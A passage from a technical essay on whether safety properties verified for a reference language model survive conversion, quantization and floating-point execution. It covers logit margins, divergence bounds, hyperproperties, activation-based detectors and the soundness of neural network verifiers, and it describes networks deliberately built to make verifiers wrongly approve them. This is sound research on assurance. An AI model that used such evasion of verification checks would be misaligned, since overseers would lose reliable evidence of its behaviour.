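Converting a model avoids much of this difficulty. Nobody could have specified in advance how the reference build should answer every prompt, but its actual answers can serve as the specification for the deployed build. If both builds help with a harmful request, the fault came from training. If only the deployed build helps, and keeps doing so over repeated runs, the fault came from the conversion.

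### What a proof about a program can establish

Computer scientists had a similar argument about proofs. C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification, had called programming "an exact science" in which one could, in principle, deduce from a program's text everything that would happen when it ran. Fetzer's 1988 article, *Program verification*, attacked this claim. Fetzer later described a choice between two kinds of verification. *Absolute* verification is conclusive but applies only to abstract things. *Relative* verification applies to physical systems but is never conclusive, because it depends on what we learn about them from experience.

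Fetzer's article caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They wrote that verification had never been presented as an absolute guarantee and that many technical papers carefully stated its limits. Fetzer answered that Hoare had presented it as one. Both points seem correct, since Hoare's statement was as strong as Fetzer took it to be and researchers in the field could do useful work without believing it.

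*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) collects the calmer replies. Bevier and two co-authors regarded verification as a physical science that aims at very accurate predictions. They conceded that physical gates don't always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but thought the gap too small to matter at that level of detail. Dobson and Randell held that a proof is evidence that a program will run correctly, not the reason it does.

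Barwise, much like Paulson, thought both sides were arguing about applied mathematics in general, where a theorem about a model is true of the real thing only to the extent that the model fits. Barwise calls forgetting this the Fallacy of Identification. Nobody can prove that a model fits, but there is unusually good reason to think that models of computers do, because people built computers and know how they work. Later experience supports this. Paulson reports that when researchers found bugs in CompCert, a formally verified compiler, the bugs were in its unverified parts.

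Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that verifying a physical program is *always* impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and some specifications, such as "The machine will print 7 or it won't", are true whatever happens. A one-step proof shows that the physical program meets such a specification. But a specification that every machine meets gives no information about any of them, so Fetzer's objection still applies to the specifications that people care about.

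Three years before Fetzer's paper, *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) described a problem that even a perfect chip would not solve: the designers' model of the world may be incomplete. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The program had done what its designers' model required, but the radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen and which the model left out.

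Smith pictures a program on the left, the world on the right, and the designers' model of the world between them. A correctness proof covers only the left-hand side. It shows that a program agrees with a specification, and both are formal descriptions written in terms of the same model. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the term "correctness" with "relative consistency". For example, if a specification asks for two numbers whose product is C, a program can meet it by answering 1 and 14 when C is 14. If the programmer then adds that neither number may be 1, the program can still meet the specification by answering −1 and −14, though the programmer wanted neither answer. According to the blogger egdaylight, Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

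Fetzer's gap lies between a program and the chip that runs it, so each new build of a converted model has to be checked for it again. Smith's gap lies between the specification and what people need from the system, and the reference build already has it. A perfect copy of the Thule system would also have reported the moon as a missile attack. Likewise, if a safety test omits a kind of harmful request, a deployed build that matches the reference build bit for bit will have the same gap.

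### A small adder, exact and inexact

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, put inexactness into the definition of computing itself. Their starting point is experimental physics, where a theory's prediction never equals the measurement exactly and physicists accept it if it comes close enough. They represent computing as a square with four corners. For a circuit that adds the binary numbers 01 and 10 (1 and 2 in decimal), the corners are:

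| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstract** | The numbers 01 and 10 | Their sum, 11 |
| **Physical** | Voltages in two input registers | Voltages in the output register |

Two routes lead from the top left corner to the top right. Someone who adds the numbers on paper goes straight along the top. The other route goes through the machine:

1. **Encode.** Set the input voltages, with high for 1 and low for 0, so that one register holds 01 and the other 10.
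2. **Evolve.** Let the circuit run, so that physics changes the voltages.
3. **Decode.** Read the output voltages by the same rule. Here both are high, which gives 11.

If both routes end at the same place, mathematicians say that the diagram *commutes*. A stricter account by Ladyman and colleagues requires exact agreement. Horsman and colleagues require only that

|abstract result − decoded result| < ε

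where ε is the tolerance. Once people have tested a device enough to trust that the diagram will commute for new inputs, they can stop doing the sum on paper and rely on the lower route. This is what Horsman and colleagues mean by computing: using a physical system to predict the result of an abstract calculation. A later paper on the same theory, *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015), defines a computer relative to a specific domain of inputs, so trust earned on one kind of input doesn't automatically extend to another.

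In the digital adder, ε can be zero. The voltages are never exactly right, but the decoding rule treats every high voltage as 1, which removes small errors. Suppose an analog adder instead uses one volt for each unit, and inputs of 1 volt and 2 volts produce an output of 2.96 volts. The decoded result is 2.96 and the abstract result is 3, so the diagram commutes only if ε is greater than 0.04.

Small errors can also add up. Horsman and colleagues note that if each step is right only to within ε, anyone chaining steps together has to track how the error grows. If every addition comes out 0.04 volts low, the total is 0.48 volts low after 12 additions and still rounds to the correct whole number, but after 13 it is 0.52 volts low and rounds to the wrong one. Digital circuits avoid this buildup by pulling each voltage back towards its proper level at every gate.

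For a working chip that runs a neural network, ε also depends on whether the top row is the program or the abstract model. It can be zero for the program, but rounding makes it nonzero for the abstract model. So the claim that a server runs the verified model is incomplete until someone says which of the two they mean.

When the two routes disagree, the diagram doesn't show where the fault is. In 2011 the OPERA experiment announced neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, but a badly connected cable had given wrong arrival times. The error was in the physicists' understanding of their apparatus, not in relativity. Similarly, if two builds of a model seem to differ in refusal rate, the fault may be in the script that counts the refusals.

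### Who sets ε

Horsman and colleagues hold that ε depends on the purpose. A student measuring a well-known device for an assignment can accept a larger error than a team looking for the Higgs boson. They also hold that computation requires a *computational entity*, someone or something that encodes the inputs and decodes the outputs. It need not be human or conscious, and whether one is present is a matter of fact. If a cat happens to type out a program that solves a differential equation, the cat isn't solving the equation, because it can't encode or decode one.

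This requirement excludes the rock, since nobody encodes anything in it, and it answers Kripke the same way an appeal to design does. It also has the odd consequence that the same circuit going through the same changes is not computing if the user leaves before reading the result. Horsman and colleagues accept this, and compare the circuit to Egyptian hieroglyphs in the centuries when nobody could read them.

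If the entity that encodes and decodes chooses ε, as might seem natural, the choice could fall to a language model's developer, supplier or user, whose interests differ. A supplier who saves money by rounding the weights benefits from a large ε. With a large enough ε, almost any machine passes. The sum of two two-bit numbers lies between 0 and 6, so a broken meter stuck at 3 is never wrong by more than 3, and with ε = 3.5 it counts as an adder. Anyone who chooses ε after seeing the errors can approve any machine, much as Putnam could by choosing a mapping after the run.

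The property that someone wants to preserve gives a less arbitrary answer. Take the analog adder again, with its output of 2.96 where the true sum is 3:

- "The sum is less than 10" is still true of the output, and would be for any error smaller than 7.
- "The sum rounds to 3" is also still true, but an error of more than 0.5 would make it false.
- "The sum is at least 3" is already false of the output, and any downward error at all would have made it so.

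An error of 0.04 preserves two of these properties but not the third, so the right ε for a machine depends on which property has to hold.

The same holds for language models, where rounding can change the chosen token when two logits are nearly tied. The change may be harmless, as when "I can't help with that" becomes "I cannot help with that", but it matters a great deal if the nearly tied tokens determine whether the model refuses or complies. Requiring identical text would reject the harmless change, while a tolerance on the average shift in the logits could allow the dangerous one.

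The quantity that ε limits also matters. Suppose two builds each refuse 98 of the same 100 harmful requests. Their refusal rates are equal, so they agree within any tolerance on the rate. But if the verified build answered requests 1 and 2 and the deployed build answers requests 3 and 4, they behave differently on four requests, and the deployed build answers two that the verified build refused. Whether the builds are close enough depends on whether the safety claim was about the overall rate or about those particular requests.

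## Which verified properties carry over to a new implementation

A claim about one request is the simplest to carry over. With greedy decoding, the deployed build gives the same answer as the verified model if the same token has the highest logit in both at every step.

### When the top choice cannot change

Suppose that for the first token of its answer to a harmful request, the reference build gives "Sorry" a logit of 14.0 and "Sure" a logit of 13.5. Suppose also that every logit in the deployed build is within ε of its reference value. In the worst case, the logit for "Sorry" falls by ε and the logit for "Sure" rises by ε.

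| ε | Lowest possible "Sorry" | Highest possible "Sure" | Can the choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.8 | 13.7 | No |
| 0.3 | 13.7 | 13.8 | Yes |

If a conversion changes each logit by at most ε, the top choice's lead can shrink by at most 2ε, so the choice stays the same if its lead is more than 2ε. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule and also an exact condition, which is that a rival overtakes the leader if its logit rises, relative to the leader's, by more than the original lead. The 2ε rule assumes the worst case, so it is sometimes too strict. For example, if a conversion raised every logit by 5, ε would be 5 but no choice would change.

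When the rule holds at every step, the two builds produce identical text. They output the same first token, so they have the same input at the second step, and so on to the end. If the lead is too small at even one step, the guarantee no longer holds.

Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and in FP16 on the same hardware. A typical logit differed by about 0.026 between the formats, and 59 of the 100 outputs diverged. In 30 of those 59, the top two logits were exactly tied at the point of divergence. On the 41 problems where the outputs agreed, the median gap between the top two logits at a comparable step was about 5.9. The error that had built up inside the network was about the same size in both groups, so whether the outputs diverged depended on the size of that gap.

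*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that quantized models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions mostly where the original model's top answer was only slightly more probable than its second. This gap was larger on average when the answer was correct. By the same reasoning, a conversion is most likely to change the refusals that the reference build only narrowly favored over complying.

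Serving software can use the rule too. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a system that recomputes a step with a slower, deterministic method only when the top token's lead is small. On Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing 18.56% of the steps was enough to make the greedy output independent of the batch.

ε is hard to determine, because an auditor can measure the largest logit change on a set of test prompts, but some other prompt may produce a larger one. A proof would have to cover every input in some range. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) defines two properties one might prove: *ε-equivalence*, where the outputs of two networks always differ by less than ε, and *top-1 equivalence*, where both networks always rank the same output highest. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows that deciding top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for networks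 built from ReLUs, a simple and common kind of unit, so no method can be fast for every pair of such networks unless P = NP.

### Distances between probabilities

Reports on compressed models rarely give the largest logit change. They usually describe how far the probabilities moved, with one of two measures. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes y,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

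The upper one, total variation, is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn P into Q. The lower one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is measured in nats. It is the average of the logarithm of P(y)/Q(y) over outcomes y drawn from P, so swapping P and Q generally changes it.

Both measures have their own version of the 2ε rule. Suppose the reference build gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that the top choice can change only if the total variation is at least half the lead, which here is 0.1. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, works out the smallest KL divergence at which a change becomes possible. In this example it is the cost of levelling the two probabilities at 0.5 each:

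0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020 nats

Models rounded to 4 bits often diverge further from the originals than that. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals, and simple rounding to 4 bits gave a median divergence of 0.108 nats per token. Divergence is averaged over tokens here, and most tokens may have changed much less, so the figure doesn't show that any particular choice changed.

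Total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence. The share of top tokens that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so an average of 0.02 usually means about 2% of the top choices are different. KL divergence has no such fixed conversion, because a few tokens with very large changes can dominate its average. When Felicio compared pairs of copies across different models and texts, the copy with the smaller KL divergence had more changed tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for the copy with the smaller total variation.

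Neither KL divergence nor the share of changed tokens shows whether the changes did any harm. Felicio describes two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence from the original on a set of mathematics problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One copy lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### Properties of one run and properties of many

Software engineers often ask for less than identical behaviour. A specification usually permits several behaviours, and an implementation *refines* the specification if it does only what the specification permits. For example, a specification might let a program handle two requests in either order, and the implementation might always handle the older one first.

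Refinement suits floating-point arithmetic well. If a proof covers every result that different orders of addition can produce, it also covers a build that always uses the same order.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe which properties refinement preserves. A *trace* is the state-by-state record of one run, and a *trace property* is a condition that each run meets or fails on its own. One of their examples is that a system may not write to the network after reading a file, which is also a sensible rule for an AI agent. When an implementation refines a specification, its runs are a subset of those the specification permits, so if every permitted run obeys the rule, every run of the implementation does too.

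Secrecy doesn't work this way. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. Someone who sees a 1 learns nothing, since the system could have produced it whatever h was. Now take an implementation that always outputs h:

| Secret bit h | Outputs the specification permits | Output of the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

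The implementation never does anything forbidden, yet it leaks the secret on every run. Detecting the fault requires comparing a run where h is 0 with a run where h is 1, so secrecy is a condition on the whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider call such conditions *hyperproperties*.

Refinement preserves a hyperproperty only if deleting runs can never make it false. The secrecy condition *observational determinism* requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to a public user continue to look the same. Deleting runs can't create a pair that violates this, so refinement preserves it. *Generalized noninterference* requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with everything the public user saw in the other. This condition fails if the implementation keeps the first two runs but omits the third. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and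 Secure Compilation* (2019) makes the same distinction for compilers, where a correct compiler preserves trace properties and those hyperproperties that deleting runs can't make false.

This can happen in ordinary, correct code. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) examines a stack (a simple data structure) that several parts of a program can use at the same time. The code refines an ideal stack in which each operation happens in a single step. But an adversary who controls the order in which the parts run can make a public variable reveal a secret one, which is impossible with the ideal stack. Attiya and Enea proposed a stricter relation, *strong observational refinement*, that rules this out. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) explains that this relation preserves every hyperproperty even when an adversary controls the order.

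A server for language models could have a similar leak. Suppose a specification lets the inference engine add numbers in any order, and the engine chooses the order based on batch size. The specification permits every answer the engine gives, but other people's traffic can affect which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the engine picks. A user could in principle learn something about how busy the server is. An evaluator who sends one request at a time to an otherwise idle machine would never notice this.

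Rates are also hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the average response time over all runs, which can't be checked from one run. Neither can a refusal rate. If the specification permits both refusing and complying, and the reference build refuses 99% of the time, an implementation that always complies still refines the specification.

When a language model samples its tokens, every token has some chance of being chosen, so nearly any text is a permitted output and refinement excludes almost nothing. A useful comparison must consider how probable each output is.

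### Rare failures

Let d be the total variation distance between the reference build's distribution of complete responses to a prompt and the deployed build's. The probability of any kind of response, such as a refusal, then differs between the builds by at most d. For example, if the reference build refuses a request 98% of the time and d is 0.01, the deployed build refuses it between 97% and 99% of the time. A safety claim that the model refuses this request at least 95% of the time would therefore carry over.

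The same limit on total variation, d = 0.01, is too loose for a failure that the reference build produces once in a million responses. It allows the whole difference between the builds to consist of extra failures of this kind, which would then occur in just over 1% of responses, about 10,000 times as often.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a related result about training in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. If an agent maximizes a flawed reward while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted policy, only the actions with the highest flawed reward become more likely. Rounding errors aren't chosen to increase a reward, but changes made by someone deliberately tampering with a model might be.

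An auditor also has to find d, and nobody can list every possible response. KL divergence helps because, as Cohen and colleagues note, the divergence over a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. At 0.0001 nats per token, about a thousandth of Felicio's median for 4-bit rounding, the divergence over a 1,000-token response is 0.1 nats.

1. The divergence over the response is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 nats.
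2. Pinsker's inequality, which *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) applies to text generated step by step, gives d ≤ √(KL/2).
3. So d ≤ √0.05, or about 0.22.

This bound allows a one-in-a-million failure probability to rise to 22%. At 0.108 nats per token, the bound exceeds 7, which gives no information because total variation can never exceed 1.

Pinsker's inequality is crude for rare events. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) has a sharper one, which for 0.1 nats limits the failure to about 1.5%. That is still 15,000 times the original rate, and better mathematics can't improve it much. Suppose the deployed build fails in 1% of its responses, and its other responses keep their relative probabilities. Then

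KL(Q‖P) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats

This build fails 10,000 times as often as the reference build and stays within the limit of 0.1.

The order of P and Q matters because KL divergence averages over the responses of the build that comes first. The calculation put the deployed build first, while Felicio, like many others, puts the original first. The original's responses almost never contain the failure, so the failure has little effect on the average. A deployed build that fails in 9% of its responses has KL(P‖Q) ≈ −ln(0.91) ≈ 0.094 nats, which is also within the limit. To measure the more informative direction, an auditor should generate responses with the deployed build and compute the probability that each build gives to every token.

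KL divergence is also hard to bound across several conversions in a row. Cohen and colleagues point out that it has no triangle inequality, so a small divergence at each of two conversions doesn't guarantee a small total. Its value depends on direction too: if the original never fails and the converted copy fails 5% of the time, KL(original‖copy) is only 0.051 nats, but KL(copy‖original) is infinite. Total variation does satisfy the triangle inequality, so the bounds for each conversion add up to a bound on the total.

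Very small divergences are also hard to measure. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard routine for computing KL divergence in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. With FP16 numbers, the routine returned a negative average for 24 of a model's 28 layers, although KL divergence can't be negative. It was least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original, where an auditor would most want a precise figure.

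A limit on probability *ratios* gives a much stronger guarantee. Suppose that, whatever the text so far, no token is more than e^0.0001 times as likely in the deployed build as in the reference build. Over 1,000 tokens, these factors multiply to at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.105, so no complete response of up to that length is more than 1.105 times as likely. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the responses in it, so it can't rise by a larger factor, and the one-in-a-million failure has a probability of at most 1.105 in a million in the deployed build.

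*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this argument to bound the chance that a model reproduces a copyrighted work, by comparing the model with one that never saw the work.

A limit on how far the logits move also limits the ratio. If every logit moves by at most ε, then at temperature 1 the numerator in the probability formula grows by at most a factor of e^ε, and the denominator shrinks by at most the same factor. A token's probability therefore rises by at most a factor of e^(2ε), so keeping the ratio within e^0.0001 requires ε to be no more than 0.00005. The typical difference between BF16 and FP16 in TinyLlama was 0.026. Even if no logit had moved further than that, the bound over 1,000 tokens would be e^52, or about 4 × 10^22. The ratio bound gives a strong guarantee, but only for builds whose arithmetic agrees very closely.

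Vyas and colleagues also show that a small KL divergence is nearly as good if the log-ratio for a complete response is rarely far from its average. The probability δ that it is far from the average is then added to the bound. For a one-in-a-million failure, δ would have to be around one in a million or less. An auditor would need about three million sampled responses without an exception to establish this with 95% confidence. If those responses came from the deployed build, the auditor could look for the failure directly, though three million would be too few for failures as rare as those in aviation's error budgets.

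### The same answers from different activations

Some safety evidence comes from a network's activations, such as a detector that reads them for signs of tampering. Matching outputs don't guarantee that this evidence carries over. Consider two builds whose last layer has two activations, and which compute each logit by multiplying the activations by a token's weights and adding the results:

| | Activations | Weights for "Sorry" | Weights for "Sure" | Logits |
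|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build A | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 7 and 5 |
| Build B | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 7 and 5 |

Build B has the same numbers as build A in the opposite order, so the two builds give the same logits for every prompt. A detector that raises an alarm when the first activation is above 2 would do so in build A but not in build B.

Someone who knew about the swap could correct the detector. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that such a correction is possible more generally. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, a single linear map turns the last-layer activations of one into those of the other. The theorem assumes *diversity*, which means roughly that the activations and the tokens' weights use all the available dimensions. It covers only the last layer,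 so earlier layers could compute quite different things, as in Chalmers's prime checker example.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that models with nearly equal probabilities need not have nearly matching activations. They construct pairs of models in which the tokens' weights are so large that almost all the probability goes to one token. The arrangement of the remaining tokens then barely affects the output, so it can differ between the models. As the weights grow, the KL divergence falls towards zero, but the activations don't change, and no linear map connects one model's activations to the other's. They also found dissimilar activations in image classifiers that performed about equally well, so the problem isn't confined to artificial examples. They propose a different distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, for which closeness does imply similar activations.

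For a rounded model the worry is smaller, because rounding doesn't change the network's layout. Each activation in the deployed build has a counterpart in the reference build, so an auditor can compare them directly. Du and colleagues made this comparison for BF16 and FP16, and found that the final activations differed by about 1% of their size in TinyLlama and 2% in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model. A distilled student may have a different number of activations, in which case there are no counterparts to compare.

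Findings from activations have margins too. If a detector's score is a weighted sum of the activations, moving the activations by a distance D changes the score by at most D times the length of the weight vector. For example, with a weight vector of length 2 and a distance of 0.3, the score moves by at most 0.6, so a score 0.7 from the threshold stays on the same side.

An auditor with access to the deployed build could also run the detector again to get a new score, but the detector's accuracy was established on the reference build's activations. Unless the deployed build's activations match those, someone has to test the detector again on cases where the right answer is known.

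### Choosing the evidence

| Verified property | Match that preserves it | Evidence that would show the match |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy answer to a particular request | Every logit within ε, and a lead of more than 2ε at each step | The leads along the answer together with a limit on ε, or identical text from both builds at every batch size in use |
| A rule that each run obeys, such as no network access after reading a file | Refinement | A proof that the deployed build does only what the specification permits |
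| Secrecy | A stricter refinement that preserves the hyperproperty in question | A proof of that relation. Tests that vary only the secret can find a leak but can't exclude one |
| A common rate, such as the refusal rate | Total variation smaller than the margin | A paired comparison on a representative sample of requests |
| A rare failure | A limit on how much more likely any response can become | A proven limit on logit changes for every prompt, or direct tests on millions of responses from the deployed build |
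| A finding about activations | Matching activations in the layer that the finding uses, directly or through a known linear map | Activations from both builds on the same text, or a new test of the detector on known cases |

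## Proofs about neural networks and the arithmetic that runs them

Only a proof can establish a limit on logit changes for every prompt. Programs called neural-network verifiers prove statements about whole ranges of inputs, so far mostly for networks much smaller than a language model.

Neural network verifiers most often prove robustness around one input, also called *local robustness*. For example, a network might have to keep labelling a picture as a stop sign when each pixel changes by up to one shade in 255. A verifier answers "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if the property holds whenever it answers "true", and *complete* if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Szász and colleagues point out that completeness is easy to get by itself. A program that searches for a counterexample and answers "true" if it finds none is complete, because it can't find one where none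 exists, but it isn't sound, because the search may miss one.

### Interval bounds on a tiny network

The simplest way to get a sound answer is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range and works out each layer's ranges from those of the layer before. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

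Label A gets the score h2 + 1.5 and label B gets the score h1. At the input (3, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 4, so A leads by 3.5. Suppose we want to know whether A still wins if each input can move by 0.5, or by 1.

| | Inputs move by up to 0.5 | Inputs move by up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2 to 4 |
| x2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2 |
| h1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 4 |
| h2 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 6 |
| A's lead, h2 − h1 + 1.5 | 1.5 to 5.5 | −0.5 to 7.5 |

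The lowest possible lead is the lowest h2 minus the highest h1, plus 1.5. It is positive for movements of up to 0.5, which proves that A wins everywhere in the region. It is negative for movements of up to 1, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

In fact A wins there too. The figure of −0.5 combines the lowest h2, which requires x1 = 2, with the highest h1, which requires x1 = 4. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls errors like this "stupid mistakes", but adds that methods based on such ranges work well in practice.

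Better verifiers carry formulas forward instead of plain ranges. In this region h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2, so x1 cancels and the lead is 2·x2 + 1.5, which is never below 1.5. A verifier can also cut the region into pieces. If it cuts at x1 = 3, plain interval bounds give a lead of at least 0.5 in each half, which completes the proof. The best current verifiers combine formulas with cutting, a method called branch and bound.

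### Bounding what the machine outputs

Verifiers also round when they compute. Carefully designed verifiers round the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so that the range always contains the exact value. This makes them sound for f, the network as pure mathematics, which Szász and colleagues call *theoretical soundness*. *Practical soundness* means bounding r, the machine's output.

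They define the deployed verification problem for an environment E, which fixes the number format, the rounding rule and the orders in which the machine may add. The task is to prove that

z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x; E) and every storable input x within δ of x*

where z stands for the leads of x*'s label over the other labels. If the order of addition can vary, r(x; E) contains every output that has a nonzero probability, so one unlucky order is enough to make the statement false. Proving robustness for f doesn't settle the question for r, because rounding can make a small positive lead negative. Disproving it for f doesn't settle the question either. The counterexample may lie between two numbers that the machine can store, or rounding may turn a slightly negative lead into a tie, which counts as a pass.

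The order of addition causes most of the difficulty. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and rounds to the nearest number it can store might have to add four numbers whose exact sum is 8. Just above 1000, this machine can store only 1010, 1020 and so on.

| Order of addition | Machine's result | Interval bounds in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 + 1000 + 4 + 4 | 8 | 8 to 8 |
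| 1000 + 4 + 4 − 1000 | 0 | 0 to 20 |

When the machine starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. The interval bounds for that order widen at each step (1000 to 1010, then 1000 to 1020), and the final interval contains both 0 and 8.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds always contain the exact sum, and that they also contain the machine's result if the verifier adds in the machine's order. If the machine may add in any order, the bounds miss a possible output for some sums. In this example, a verifier that started with −1000 + 1000 would report a sum of exactly 8, which is correct for f, but a machine that starts with 1000 + 4 outputs 0.

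A verifier could add the numbers in the worst possible order, but nobody knows an efficient way to find that order. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always produce it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which would rule out an efficient method unless P = NP.

Jia and Rinard had warned in 2021 that rounding could lead a verifier to approve a network wrongly. Szász and colleagues tested how badly this can go by building networks that behave differently in different environments. One of them labelled 98.11% of a set of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They then ran eight well-known verifiers in ten set-ups:

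| What the network's behaviour depended on | Set-ups that detected it |
|---|---|
| Number format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest case | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder case | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest case | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues ran the network in the hardest case in eight environments, and it never misbehaved. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, since it is very hard to list every order of operations that a complex system might use. The results show that a proof about f gives no protection against a supplier who has tampered with the weights, though they don't show that ordinary networks often fail, since all these networks were built to deceive.

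Rounding also causes trouble when a verifier answers "false", because someone has to check its counterexample on a real machine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual contest handles this. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the specification only to within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. The 2026 judges ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If an output met the specification only to within 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

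### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

One repair is to prove a limit on the rounding error and subtract it from the lead. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for a fast kind of check that relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the lead by at most L × d. In exact arithmetic, the label can't change within a distance ε if

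lead > L × ε

For the tiny network above, L is 2. The lead at (3, 1) is 3.5, so A leads by at least 1.5 everywhere within a distance of 1.

Rounded arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and requires

rounded lead − L × ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

E_centre bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and E_ball bounds it at any other input within ε. If each were 0.1 in the example, the result would be 3.5 − 2 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the certificate would still hold.

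Both limits come from following the error through the network layer by layer:

D_k = α_k × D_(k−1) + β_k

D_k is the largest possible error after layer k, α_k is the largest factor by which the layer can amplify an error it receives, and β_k is the rounding error the layer adds.

In standard error analysis, the limit on a sum's rounding error depends on how many numbers there are and how large they are, but not on their order. For the four numbers on the three-digit machine, the limit is about 30, which allows any result from −22 to 38, including both 8 and 0. This approach can therefore, in principle, handle a machine that reorders its sums, but the range it gives is very wide. It also assumes standard rounding, which Murray notes specialized chip code may not follow.

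Murray also measured how much rounding matters, starting from an existing, formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions. On three ordinary image classifiers running in FP32, Murray found false certificates, but only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances people normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search through real images found none. Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors large. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. For a classifier of small colour photographs, at least 7.9% of certificates were false. The exact certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones, but Murray's new check rejects every certificate that these searches showed to be false.

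The new check certifies fewer inputs. In an earlier version of the paper, the share of test images certified in FP32 fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for the digits, and from 46.12% to 18.90% for the colour photographs. When there is time before deployment, Murray also runs each test image in 64-bit arithmetic and measures the actual rounding error for that image, which recovers most of the loss on the photographs. The measurement can replace only E_centre, because nobody can run all of an image's neighbours.

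The main alternative, a verifier called ERAN, loses most of its certificates on most of Murray's models when it accounts for FP32 rounding. The methods that Szász and colleagues caused to give wrong results also include two of those in ERAN, DeepZ and DeepPoly.

Certification is much harder at lower precision. In the earlier version, Murray's check certified no test images in FP16. The bounds are useful only if n × u is well below 1, where n is the number of terms in each sum and u is the largest relative error of one rounding. For FP16, u is 1/2048, and for BF16 it is 1/256. With the 4,096 products in each of Llama's logits, n × u is 2 in FP16 and 16 in BF16. Many chips keep the running total in more digits than the inputs have, which reduces the error, but a proof would then have to model the chip's arithmetic. Murray's theory also leaves out activation functions that the machine has to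 round, and language models use several.

### Verifying the code, or changing the arithmetic

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, using tools that engineers already use on ordinary software. These tools account for the number format and order of operations specified in the code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can matter even for a single line of code. In exact arithmetic, the function x / (|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows. In FP32, however, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x, so a proof that the function never decreases would not hold for the program.

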